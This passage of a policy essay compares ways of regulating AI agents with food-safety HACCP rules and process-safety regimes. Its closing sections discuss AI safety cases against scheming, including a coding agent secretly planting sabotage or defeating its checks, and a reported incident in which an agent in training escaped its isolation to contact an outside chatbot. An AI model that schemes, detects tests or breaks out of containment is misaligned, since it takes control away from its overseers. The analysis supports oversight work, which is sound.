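| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were nearly three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly over that period, mostly through training whose effects perplexity does not measure.

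Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily worsen a model's perplexity without making the model weaker. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary English is infinite and it complies with any limit. An auditor would catch that trick, but might struggle if a developer switched to a different training objective or an odd way of dividing text into tokens.

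Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, and considers that method more likely to produce behaviour developers did not intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, the limit would encourage the riskier kind of progress, much as the truck test left manufacturers free to save fuel on the motorway.

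Larsen and colleagues accept most of these criticisms but still support a limit. They think companies could amend it as they noticed people gaming it, and would have a common standard and could add others to it. They also think a limit would be harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough.

Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear but harder to measure, and the result of a test for evading monitoring depends heavily on whether the model detects the test. Perplexity seems useful as one published figure among several. A binding limit on perplexity alone would be a poor way to control agents because the score, like the training total, does not reflect an agent's tools.

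### Liability after the harm

A legislature can avoid designing a test by making firms pay for the harm their agents cause. Under strict liability, a firm pays however careful it was, so it has a reason to look for any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, including harm in conditions no regulator thought of. Liability depends on harm in actual use, so a firm cannot escape it with software that behaves safely only when it detects a test.

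The victim still has to prove what caused the loss. When an agent pays a forged invoice, the fault may lie in the developer's latest update, the deployer's instructions, a supplier's hacked website or some combination, and the victim usually has none of the logs. Some harms can be proved only across a population. The estimate of 4,100 deaths from truck emissions is statistical, and no family could have shown that a particular engine killed their relative. Small losses also go unclaimed, because hardly anyone sues over $2, even if a million other people lost the same amount.

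Liability weakens further when a firm cannot pay. Suppose an agent has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50 million of harm, and a $20,000 safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would cut the expected harm from $50,000 to $25,000, so it is worth buying. But a start-up with $5 million can lose no more than that. The safeguard would cut its own expected loss only from $5,000 to $2,500, so it has no financial reason to spend $20,000. Compulsory insurance would help if premiums reflected the risk, but insurers would then need a way to measure how safe the agent is. No company or insurer could pay for the largest harms that people fear from AI, and compensation would come too late.

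### Narrow tasks with countable errors

Outcome standards suit agents best where mistakes are easy to count and correct, and common enough to measure. An agent that copies invoice details into an accounting system is a good candidate because each entry is right or wrong, and a clerk can check it against the original.

To enforce a limit of one wrong entry in 1,000, an inspector could draw 10,000 entries at random from last quarter's work and pass the agent if no more than four are wrong. An agent right at the limit would pass less than 3% of the time, while one that makes a mistake once in 5,000 entries would pass about 95% of the time. Food regulators use similar counts when they test meat samples for Salmonella.

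The inspector picks the entries after the agent has done the work, so the agent cannot detect a test, and the sample is drawn from the firm's real mix of invoices. The firm must keep the originals, and someone other than the agent must do the checking. The method would work equally well for an agent that books appointments or sorts customer complaints. It would not work for a rare payment large enough to empty an account, because a sample of last quarter's work would almost certainly miss it, and even if the sample caught it, the money would already be gone.

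## Management-based regulation and the evidence from food safety

Sampling works for errors that are common and easy to recognise. When failures are rare or hidden and firms work differently, a regulator may not be able to test for the result or specify the right safeguard. It can still require each firm to work out what could go wrong and plan against it. American food regulators have relied on this method since the 1990s.

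### Three stages and two conditions

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides a firm's activity into planning, acting and output, where output includes side effects on the public. A regulator can intervene at any of these stages. For a juice maker, it could impose a management duty to analyse how germs might get into the juice (planning), a prescriptive rule to install a particular heater (acting), or an outcome standard to keep bacteria in the bottle below a set count (output).

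The choice depends on how cheaply the government can measure the result, or something that closely tracks it, and on how much firms vary, both from site to site and over time. An industry of identical plants that all replaced their equipment every year would still count as varied, because a rule about equipment would soon be out of date.

| | Firms alike, technology stable | Firms varied, or technology changing |
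|---|---|---|
| **Result cheap to measure** | Prescriptive rule or outcome standard | Outcome standard |
| **Result costly to measure** | Prescriptive rule | Management-based regulation |

The bottom right corner is the hardest case for a regulator, and it is where the firm's knowledge of its own equipment and staff is most valuable. American rules for chemical plants are based on this reasoning, as is Coglianese and Crum's preference for regulating AI through management duties.

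The table shows only where the argument for choosing a management duty over the alternatives is strongest. Even there, the duty may fail if inspectors lack the expertise to judge the plans, a problem the National Academies warned about.

### Requiring the plan, the action or both

A regulator that chooses a management duty still has to decide whether to require a firm to write a plan, to carry out whatever plan it has, or both. Coglianese and Lazer model this decision from the firm's side.

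Suppose a plan costs the firm C to prepare. Carrying it out then brings a net gain M, which is negative if the precautions cost the firm more than they save it. The firm learns M only by doing the planning, so beforehand it has only an expected value, E(M). Without any regulation:

> the firm plans if E(M) − C > 0
>
> the firm carries out the plan if M > 0

The answer therefore depends on how far the firm's interests overlap with the public's:

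| Does planning pay the firm? | Does carrying out the plan pay the firm? | What the government needs to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing; a voluntary scheme is enough |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan |
| No | No | Both |

Enforcement adds two expected penalties, one for failing to plan and one for ignoring a plan. Each equals the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that the regulator detects the offence. If ignoring a plan carries an expected penalty of $50,000, a firm will take precautions that cost it up to that amount.

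If a regulator makes firms fix the hazards they find but doesn't enforce planning, it can discourage them from planning. Coglianese and Lazer imagine a firm that sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a way to save $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. But if there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a hazard that the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million on, the expected value becomes $100,000 − $200,000 = −$100,000, and the firm is better off not planning. A firm that has already planned has a reason to hide any such hazard it found.

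Coglianese and Lazer think most problems, including food safety, need both requirements. Investigators often cannot trace an illness to a particular factory, so the factory bears only part of the cost of making people ill. But a firm's expertise matters most for hazards an inspector would miss, which are also the easiest to leave out of the plan.

### A hazard plan for apple juice

Meat inspectors used to rely on sight, touch and smell, a method nicknamed "poke and sniff" that could not detect bacteria. Laboratory tests can detect them, but perishable food may have left the factory before the results arrive, and contamination can vary so much within a batch that a few samples miss it.

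Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP) moves attention from the finished food to the process that makes it. A small factory that makes apple juice might work through it like this:

| Step | What the factory does |
|---|---|
| Draw the process | Apples arrive; staff sort, wash and press them; the juice passes through a heater, a chiller and a bottling machine |
| List the hazards | *E. coli* from manure in the orchard; patulin, a toxin from mould on rotten apples; broken glass |
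| Choose the critical control points | Sorting, to remove rotten fruit; the heater, to kill bacteria; a scanner after bottling, to find glass |
| Set a limit at each point | For the heater, at least 71°C for six seconds |
| Monitor | A thermometer records the temperature continuously, and an operator checks it every hour |
| Correct | If the temperature drops, a valve sends the juice back for reheating; staff hold any suspect bottles and find the cause |
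| Verify | A supervisor checks the thermometer against an accurate one and reviews the week's records |
| Keep records | The factory files the plan, the temperature charts and a note of every correction |

The heater's limit is as exact as any prescriptive rule, but the factory chose it and must be able to justify it. An inspector who visits in March can read records of how the heater ran on a night in January, though she depends on the factory to have kept them honestly.

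The US Department of Agriculture ordered meat and poultry plants to adopt HACCP in 1996. Its inspectors kept examining carcasses, as the law required, so for meat the new system supplemented "poke and sniff" inspection. American plants can use a HACCP plan without prior approval, although the government can later find it inadequate. Canada required fish processors to get approval in advance, which Coglianese and Lazer attribute to its regulator having more resources.

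### Juice and the pasteurisation objection

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees most other American food, extended HACCP to juice in 2001. *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration’s Final Juice HACCP* (Minor and Parrett, 2017) estimates that the rule prevented 462 to 508 illnesses a year and finds that its benefits compare favourably with its cost.

The study applied difference-in-differences to outbreak data from 1998 to 2008. This method subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group that a rule affects over the same period. If juice illnesses fell by 600 a year while illnesses in the comparison group fell by 100, the estimated effect would be 500. The subtraction removes trends that the two groups share, such as better reporting, but not the effect of anything else that happened only to juice. Illness counts can also jump because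 one bad batch can make hundreds of people ill.

Even if the estimate is right, the effect may have come from pasteurisation rather than planning. The FDA's rule also required processors to treat juice so that the most resistant relevant germ fell by a factor of 100,000, and most did this by pasteurising it. Heating juice kills the bacteria that caused the worst outbreaks, including one in 1996 in which unpasteurised apple juice from Odwalla killed a small child. If so, a rule requiring all juice to be pasteurised would have achieved the same result without a hazard analysis.

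Defenders of the rule can fairly reply that an order to pasteurise would have excluded ultraviolet light and high pressure, which can also meet the target and which some producers prefer because heat changes the taste. Pasteurisation fails when the heater runs too cool, and the plan provides the monitoring that catches this. Heating also does not reliably remove patulin or broken glass.

The reply shows that plans are useful alongside a treatment requirement, but not that they caused the fall in illness. I think the sceptic is right that the treatment probably caused most of that fall.

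The FDA justified HACCP partly on the grounds that no two processors use the same combination of fruit source, technique and building. But these differences rule out a prescriptive rule only if they change which safeguard works, and heating juice to 71°C kills *E. coli* regardless of the building.

### Chicken and the Salmonella limit

The 1996 meat rule is even harder to interpret because it introduced hazard plans together with written cleaning procedures, testing for *E. coli* and a limit on how often *Salmonella* could turn up in government samples. Contamination then fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the product, and Coglianese and Lazer report that illnesses from seven major food bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. These are before-and-after figures for the whole package, so nobody can credit the declines to the hazard plans alone.

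*Estimating Changes in Public Health Following Implementation of Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point in the United States Broiler Slaughter Industry* (Williams and Ebel, 2012) combines slaughterhouse surveys with records of human illness to model how cleaner chicken affected human health. The share of contaminated carcasses fell by 56% between 1995 and 2000. Chicken caused an estimated total of about 190,000 fewer *Salmonella* cases in 2000 than in 1996, though the uncertainty is very wide, from 37,000 to 560,000. From 2000 to 2007 contamination fell by only another 13%, with no statistically significant drop in illness.

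Plants began working under hazard plans only in the late 1990s, so the early gains came while the plans were new. After 2000 the plans remained in force, and the *Salmonella* limit stayed the same. It allowed 12 positive carcasses in a set of 51, which suited an industry where about 20% of chickens carried the bacterium. Once a plant had cut its rate to 10%, it would pass the test 99.9% of the time, so further improvement would barely raise its chance of passing. In 2011 the Department of Agriculture lowered the allowance to 5 in 51, and the same plant would pass that test only about 60% of the time.

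In 2008, the department had also begun publishing the names of plants with poor results. *Producer Response to Public Disclosure of Food-Safety Information* (Ollinger and Bovay, 2020) found that plants reduced contamination in response to disclosure and to the tighter limit. This suggests that external pressure revived progress that the plans had not sustained, although progress may have slowed because the easiest improvements came first.

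Publicity mattered partly because the department had lost some of its power to punish. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that the *Salmonella* limits exceeded the department's legal authority because they partly measured contamination already on the meat when it reached the plant.

The limit is also weak because it counts contaminated birds rather than sick people. The department's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) now judges each plant on its samples over a moving 52-week window, publishes its category and prioritizes failing plants for closer review. Food Safety Magazine reports that this has made contaminated poultry less common without reducing foodborne illness. One possible reason is that a test for any *Salmonella* doesn't distinguish a bird with a trace of a mild strain from one with a heavy dose of a dangerous strain. FSIS still attributes about 125,000 illnesses a year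 to chicken and almost 43,000 to turkey, according to Quality Assurance Magazine's *USDA withdraws proposed Salmonella framework for raw poultry products*.

In 2024 FSIS proposed new standards based on both the amount and the strain of Salmonella in poultry. It withdrew the proposal in April 2025, after receiving more than 7,000 public comments. Objectors had questioned the agency's legal authority and the science, according to CIDRAP's *USDA withdraws proposal to reduce Salmonella in poultry*.

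FSIS then moved back towards planning in June 2026, when it announced a voluntary pilot in which poultry plants can measure *Salmonella* at points throughout their process or add control points to their hazard plans. Participating plants may also ask to do some of their routine sampling less often, according to The Poultry Site's *USDA launches Salmonella pilot project for raw poultry plants* (2026).

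### Planning laws for toxic chemicals

State laws on toxic chemicals give a better test of planning alone, because they called for plans without setting a new limit. Massachusetts, for example, requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to study where the chemicals go and identify ways to use less. A state-authorised planner must certify the plan, but the firm does not have to carry it out. The state hopes that firms will find savings they had never looked for.

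In a survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Massachusetts firms cut their use of toxic chemicals by 41% between 1990 and 1999, and the state attributed part of that cut to its law. But toxic emissions also fell by more than the national average in several other New England states without comparable laws.

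*Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear, 2007) dealt with that problem by comparing plants under different laws over time. It covered planning laws in 14 states and used records from about 31,000 manufacturing plants. Plants subject to the laws cut their toxic releases by roughly 30% more than would have been expected without them, and were more likely to change their processes to create less pollution. The effect seems to have faded after about six years.

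That is a substantial fall for a law that does not require anyone to act on the plan. But the plants reported their own releases, so some of the fall could reflect changes in reporting. Toxic chemicals are also expensive to buy and dispose of, which gives firms a reason to use less anyway, so a precaution that saves no money would be a harder test of this kind of law.

### What inspectors could judge

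Early reviews of HACCP found that many plans were poor. The Department of Agriculture examined 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations in 44. The hazard analysis was incomplete in 42 of them. The 47 plants were less than 1% of all plants and may not have been typical, but each already had government inspectors on site.

Those inspectors could check whether a plant followed its plan, but they generally lacked the training in microbiology to judge whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices told GAO that reviewing every plan could take up to five more years.

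The FDA visited each fish processor about once a year and looked at one product line. That line was not running in about half of the visits, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most processors still had plans that did not comply with it.

### The Boar's Head outbreak

Boar's Head is an American brand of deli meat. In 2024, liverwurst from its plant in Jarratt, Virginia, carried *Listeria*, a bacterium that can grow in a refrigerator and is especially dangerous to old people. FSIS's *Review of the Boar's Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025) reports that 61 people in 19 states fell ill, of whom 60 went to hospital and ten died. Inspectors had recorded 69 violations at the plant between August 2023 and early August 2024, according to Meat+Poultry's *USDA reports Boar's Head plant with inadequate sanitation practices*.

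The Jarratt plant's approach to *Listeria* was weak from the start. Federal rules let a producer of ready-to-eat meat treat the product after cooking to kill the bacterium, add something that slows its growth, do both, or rely on sanitation alone. Jarratt relied on sanitation alone, although its meat lay exposed between cooking and packaging. A government assessment in 2022 had found that its *Listeria* testing plan did not list every surface that touched food. The lawyer Bill Marler (2026) notes in *I asked USDA where the Boar’s Head criminal investigation stands* that the plant also had no written plan to stop workers carrying contamination between production lines, which shared a room with no walls between them.

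Inspections under the sanitation requirements, by contrast, did expose the problem. These requirements mix regulatory styles, since a plant writes its own cleaning procedures but must also meet general standards for its building and equipment. Inspectors easily recognised violations. Between February and July 2024, they found meat residue on equipment during nine checks before work began. They also found black mould, dripping condensation and flies in vats of pickling solution.

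FSIS (2024) recorded 35 violations in 1,048 checks over six months but no enforcement action. The agency's early-warning system tracks how often a plant breaks the rules most relevant to public health. Jarratt's rate was 1.47%, below the warning level of 2.49%, and all the government's routine product samples from those six months were acceptable. A violation rate like this can look reassuring when inspectors make many uneventful checks, even if the same serious fault keeps returning.

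Each time, the plant had to restore sanitary conditions, but nobody with the power to stop production acted on the pattern. Marler notes in *Has FSIS been “asleep at the switch” since 2022?* that the 2022 assessment ended with the words "No follow up visit is necessary". GAO had warned two decades earlier that inspectors did not consistently identify repeat violations, partly because the department had no uniform criteria for them. Coglianese and Lazer thought flexible plans were partly responsible, because every violation under them is different. That explanation hardly fits Jarratt, where inspectors kept finding old meat on equipment that was supposed to be clean.

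Enforcement was therefore the clearest failure. The plan also left the plant with little protection once cleaning failed, and the law allowed that. A prescriptive rule requiring a treatment after cooking would have made customers' safety depend less on how well the night shift cleaned the machines.

Testing the finished product caught the problem only after people had fallen ill, when Maryland's health department found *Listeria* in an unopened package from a shop. Federal officers then took 81 samples inside the plant, and only one tested positive. It came from a pallet jack that moved between the raw and ready-to-eat areas. A routine programme with far fewer samples could easily have found nothing.

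The company had strong commercial reasons to avoid an outbreak. It recalled more than 7 million pounds of meat, stopped making liverwurst and kept the plant closed until February 2026. But it would have had to pay for better cleaning every day, and it suffered these losses only after the outbreak.

FSIS has since told inspectors to check *Listeria* risks every week at all ready-to-eat plants, and federal inspectors have replaced the state ones at Jarratt. The agency is also extending its environmental sampling at plants nationwide (Food Safety Magazine, *USDA-FSIS to Roll Out Listeria Environmental Sampling Program Nationwide at RTE Facilities*) and expanding its tests at deli counters (Beach, 2026, *USDA to expand testing at deli counters*). But in March 2025 the government abolished the scientific committee that was due to review FSIS's *Listeria* policy.

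The regulator has also received little outside scrutiny. The department's inspector general planned to examine federal oversight of Virginia's meat inspectors, but USDA OIG's *Audit Work Plan* lists that review as cancelled in 2025. The public-safety pages of USDA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) describe three animal-fighting cases but do not mention Boar's Head. Fortune (2025) reported that the Justice Department was considering criminal charges in January 2025. When Marler asked FSIS in June 2026 about the status of any criminal referral, the agency sent 78 pages of records that did not include this information.

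## Process safety: hazard management duties and safety cases

Process safety is the prevention of rare but catastrophic releases of toxic or flammable material, and of the fires and explosions that can follow. Engineers treat it separately from ordinary workplace safety, which deals with falls, burns and crushed fingers. Inspectors at the Boar's Head plant saw the dirt months before anyone fell ill, but a refinery or oil platform can run for years without a visible warning before an explosion kills dozens of people in one evening.

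A site can have few everyday injuries and still be bad at preventing major accidents. BP's refinery at Texas City recorded its lowest injury rate ever in 2004, and in March 2005 an explosion there killed 15 people. On 20 April 2010, managers from BP and from Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, were visiting the rig partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work. The well blew out that night, and 11 of the crew died.

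Gloves and handrails prevent many injuries, but they don't stop a tank from overfilling. Injuries are also common enough to show a trend, unlike explosions. Suppose a site has 20 injuries a year and a 1 in 500 annual chance of a fatal explosion. The manager will notice within a year if injuries double. But if the chance of an explosion doubles, the probability of a year without one falls only from 99.8% to 99.6%, so the manager will probably see no change.

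### The American programmes

OSHA issued its process safety management standard in 1992, after a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984 and an explosion at a plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 in 1989. The EPA followed in 1996 with its risk management programme, which covers about 12,000 sites, many of them also under OSHA's standard. OSHA is responsible for protecting workers at these sites, and the EPA is responsible for protecting the neighbours.

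A plant generally comes under these rules if it holds more than a set quantity of a listed chemical. Under OSHA's standard, the firm must:

- analyse what could go wrong, and repeat the analysis at least every five years;
- write operating procedures, including procedures for starting up and shutting down;
- review changes to equipment, chemicals or procedures before making them, a duty called "management of change";
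- train its workers, maintain critical equipment and investigate incidents;
- audit its own compliance every three years.

The EPA imposes similar duties on operators of the more hazardous processes. It also requires an estimate of how far the worst possible release would spread and a record of accidents from the past five years.

These are mainly management duties, in line with Coglianese and Lazer's argument. Neither agency has to approve the hazard analysis before a plant starts up, so a great deal depends on later inspection.

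At Texas City, that inspection hardly happened. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's 2007 account, operators were restarting a 170-foot tower that separated components of petrol on the day of the explosion. The written procedure specified about 6.5 feet of liquid at the bottom, but the operators pumped liquid in for hours with the outlet closed, until it stood more than 150 feet high. The gauge showed less than 10 feet, and a second high-level alarm failed to sound. The liquid overflowed into an old vent stack that opened to the air, and the vapour ignited.

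Operators had improvised before. Most of the tower's 17 start-ups in the previous five years had also involved abnormally high levels, and managers had neither enforced the procedure nor updated it. The refinery had also put office trailers for contractors close to the unit. Its management-of-change procedure required a review of their location, but people moved in before the review was complete. All 15 people who died were in or near the trailers.

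In 1992, under the refinery's previous owner, OSHA had cited it for a similar vent stack but dropped the citation in a settlement. In the ten years before the explosion, the agency carried out only nine of the detailed planned inspections it had designed for the standard, none at a refinery. BP's own auditors had also reported many of the weaknesses.

Accidents have since become less common. Sites under the EPA's programme reported about 150 a year between 2004 and 2013 and about 100 a year between 2016 and 2020. The rules may have contributed, but there is no comparison group to test this, unlike with the planning laws on toxic chemicals. Over the same years, old plants closed, equipment improved and insurers pressed firms to take fewer risks. Firms also report their own accidents, and a leak that sends one worker to hospital counts the same in the total as an explosion that destroys a street.

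The list of chemicals has gaps too. In 2013 a fertiliser store in West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. The EPA's programme covered the site because of its ammonia, but the explosion came from ammonium nitrate, which was not on the list.

### The dispute over audits and safer technology

After the West explosion, the EPA added three requirements for some sites in January 2017: hiring outside auditors, studying safer technologies and looking for the root causes of accidents. It rescinded all three in December 2019, under a new administration. In February 2024 it issued a new rule with similar requirements, which also obliged firms to install safeguards in certain cases. In March 2025 it announced that it was reconsidering that rule.

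EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, proposed in February 2026, would undo much of the 2024 rule. According to the law firm Sidley's briefing *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026), only newly designed and built processes would need the study of safer technology. The proposal would also drop the 2024 rule's requirement that some sites, such as refineries that use highly toxic hydrofluoric acid, adopt at least one safer design or other protective measure.

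The 2024 rule required an outside audit at sites that had reported earlier accidents, according to AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health specialists. Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* describes two options the EPA now offers. The agency could abolish these audits, or it could require them only at sites with two reportable accidents in five years and end that requirement after ten years. It would also remove the "cooling-off" period for auditors, which helps keep them independent of the firms they check.

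The basic duties to analyse hazards, write procedures and control changes have stayed in every version of the rules. Governments have disagreed about whether an outsider checks the plan and whether the firm has to act on what it finds, the two points where Texas City was weakest.

### Piper Alpha and the British safety case

Britain made the regulator's agreement a condition of operating offshore after the destruction of Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform off Scotland, killed 167 people on 6 July 1988. During the day, workers had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. The night crew did not know this and started the pump when the other one stopped. Fuel leaked past the plate and exploded. The blast broke through walls designed only to resist fire, and two connected platforms kept pumping oil while Piper Alpha burned, before the gas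 pipelines burst as well.

Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990. The platform had a permit system meant to prevent this mistake, but the workers had followed it loosely. A government inspector had visited the month before the accident and found nothing seriously wrong, but Cullen judged the visit superficial. Existing regulations dealt largely with particular pieces of equipment, and nobody had to show that the platform as a whole could survive a major fire. Cullen recommended requiring operators to show this in a safety case. He also wanted to move responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The government accepted all 106 recommendations, and the safety case regulations took effect in 1993.

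*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases in Britain to the nuclear industry in 1965. In an offshore safety case, the operator describes the platform, identifies what could cause a major accident, estimates how likely and how severe each would be, and explains the controls. The operator must then argue that the remaining risk is "as low as reasonably practicable". The platform cannot operate until the Health and Safety Executive accepts the case, and the operator must revise it when the platform changes significantly.

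"Reasonably practicable" has a particular meaning in British law. Suppose a blast wall costs £3 million and would halve the annual chance of an accident that kills 50 people, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Over a platform's remaining 20 years:

> expected lives saved = 50 × (1/1,000 − 1/2,000) × 20 = 0.5

If the analysis values a life at £2 million, the wall costs £3 million and brings £1 million of benefit, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But since 1949 the courts have required a precaution unless its cost is *grossly* disproportionate to the risk it removes. The law does not fix the multiple at which a cost becomes gross, and three times the benefit may not be enough, so the operator may well have to build the wall. The regime therefore combines a management duty to analyse hazards with a principle for deciding how much safety is enough.

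### Deepwater Horizon

American offshore regulators had considered making safety management programmes compulsory since the early 1990s, but the programmes were still voluntary in 2010. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster found that in the final week BP repeatedly changed its plan for temporarily closing the well without formally assessing the risk. The crew then tested whether the cement at the bottom was holding back the oil and gas. The pressure readings showed that it was not, but the crew and BP's supervisors on the rig convinced themselves that the readings had a harmless explanation. Federal rules did not require this test or describe how to interpret it.

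The government had approved BP's plan for responding to a spill in the Gulf of Mexico, but evidently nobody with the power to reject the plan had read it closely. The plan discussed protecting walruses, which do not live in the Gulf, and named as a wildlife adviser a scientist who had died several years earlier.

The regulator also collected revenue from the companies it supervised, a conflict of interest much like the one Cullen had criticised in Britain. After the disaster, the United States made safety management programmes compulsory offshore. The commission recommended an approach closer to the British safety case, with a separate case for each installation, but the government did not adopt it.

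### What the North Sea records can show

British waters have not had another disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha. That is weaker evidence than it sounds. Production began in 1967, and Piper Alpha was the only disaster of its size in the 21 years to 1988. If such disasters struck at random at that rate, the chance of none in the 33 years since the regulations took effect would be:

> e^(−33/21) ≈ 21%

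So even if safety cases had achieved nothing, there would have been about a one in five chance of the same clean record.

Leaks of oil and gas are a better measure, because they are more frequent and every such fire starts with one. In 2010 British operators set themselves a target of halving reported leaks within three years, and they came close to meeting it. But HSE examined nearly 100 installations between 2004 and 2007 and found widespread problems with the maintenance of safety-critical equipment, although it had accepted their safety cases. In 2012 gas leaked from the Elgin platform for seven weeks and, fortunately, did not ignite.

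Norway has made similar gains without British-style safety cases. Its regulator sets mostly general requirements, holds operators responsible for their own control systems and gives consent at major stages of a project. Larger leaks fell from about 40 a year around 2000 to about 10 in 2007. The British gains may therefore owe less to the safety case itself than to features the two countries share, including specialist regulators and elected safety representatives on the platforms.

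The presidential commission reported that between 2004 and 2009 the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies worked in both. However, most offshore deaths come from individual accidents such as falls and lifting operations, whose frequency is a poor guide to the risk of a blowout.

In a 2018 report, the National Academies did not find any one style of regulation best for high-hazard industries in general. They advised regulators to choose according to the hazard and the abilities of the firms and inspectors involved. They also considered the effect of rules against catastrophes inherently hard to assess because catastrophes are rare. The argument for safety cases therefore rests mainly on engineering judgement and the findings of inquiries after disasters, with little statistical support.

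### Claim, argument and evidence for a coding agent

A safety case has three basic parts: a *claim* about what is safe, in what setting and to what degree; *evidence* in the form of test results, records and analyses; and an *argument* for why that evidence supports the claim. Reviewers look for *defeaters*, reasons the argument might fail.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, drafted one for an imaginary company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants an AI agent based on Google DeepMind's model Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. A shortened version looks like this:

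| Part | RobotCorp's safety case |
|---|---|
| Claim | Over the next three months, the chance that the agent causes unacceptable harm is below 1 in 10,000. "Unacceptable" means a loss above $10 million, any death or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products |
| Argument | Divide that allowance by cause: 1 in 20,000 for human malice, 1 in 40,000 for mistakes and 1 in 40,000 for scheming, in which the agent secretly works against the company. Against scheming, rely on checks before new code enters the product and on physical limits in the robot that software cannot override |
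| Evidence | The share of deliberately planted sabotage that the checks catch; whether different checking tools miss the same faults; a timed drill in which staff suspend the agent and withdraw its code |
| Defeaters | The agent might spread an attack across several harmless-looking changes; it might have helped to write the tools that check it |

The case also limits the claim to one version of the model, its surrounding software and its permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can propose code but cannot add it to the product until the company has repeated its checks. Chemical engineers call this practice management of change.

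The numbers show how demanding such a claim is. Barrett and colleagues cautiously assume that the agent is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with the company's. Suppose it attempts sabotage once in the three months, and the robot's physical limits stop nine harmful changes out of ten (an invented figure). If the checks miss a share *m* of such attempts, the company needs:

> 1 × m × 0.1 < 1/40,000, so m < 1/4,000

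To show this with 95% confidence, testers would have to plant about 12,000 realistic, independent acts of sabotage, and the checks would have to catch every one. The multiplication also assumes that the checks and the physical limits fail independently, so the safety case no longer holds if the agent finds a fault that defeats both.

RobotCorp had nothing like this evidence. The draft lists nearly all the tests of the new controls as still to be done, and one of its listed defeaters is that the 1 in 10,000 target has no derivation. The team therefore switched from deciding whether to deploy the agent to deciding whether to fund further work on the controls. Barrett and colleagues count this as a success of the method, which is reasonable, since a company under commercial pressure might have deployed the agent before doing that work.

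### Safety cases at the AI companies

Developers have begun to write such arguments. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. The company argued that a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and to have "situational awareness", meaning an understanding of its own position and of how people were monitoring it. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro had neither ability.

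Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on that case. Their report, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), praises DeepMind for publishing the case but finds serious gaps. The case did not define "severe harm" or describe the system in which the model would operate. It covered "internal deployment" without making clear whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment.

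The reviewers also disputed the premise about stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which involved no concealment, disabled 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. A saboteur with the same access could send out the same update on purpose, so the example applies to DeepMind's case about deliberate sabotage even though the CrowdStrike failure was an accident. The reviewers also thought the tests gave only weak support to the claim that the model lacked the two abilities in real use.

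A customer cannot simply reuse a developer's safety case. When engineers at the fictional RobotCorp try to reuse DeepMind's, they find that its argument relies on Google's own oversight, which does not come with the model. In other safety-critical industries, component suppliers state the conditions under which their safety claims hold, and Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to do the same. If developers don't, each deployer has to build and justify its own controls, and many will lack the expertise.

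OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, extends the idea to training, when a model may already be able to act but has not yet passed the tests for release. It proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

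In November, OpenAI described its procedures in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that the review covers both the model and its safeguards, and that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. An internal advisory group can examine these decisions, and a board committee supervises them. Under the British offshore rules, an outside regulator would also have to agree.

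An incident in September tested part of such an argument. An agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours, 日本時事新聞 reports. A safety case would have looked sound if it relied on detection, but not if it relied on a quick response. OpenAI says it can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

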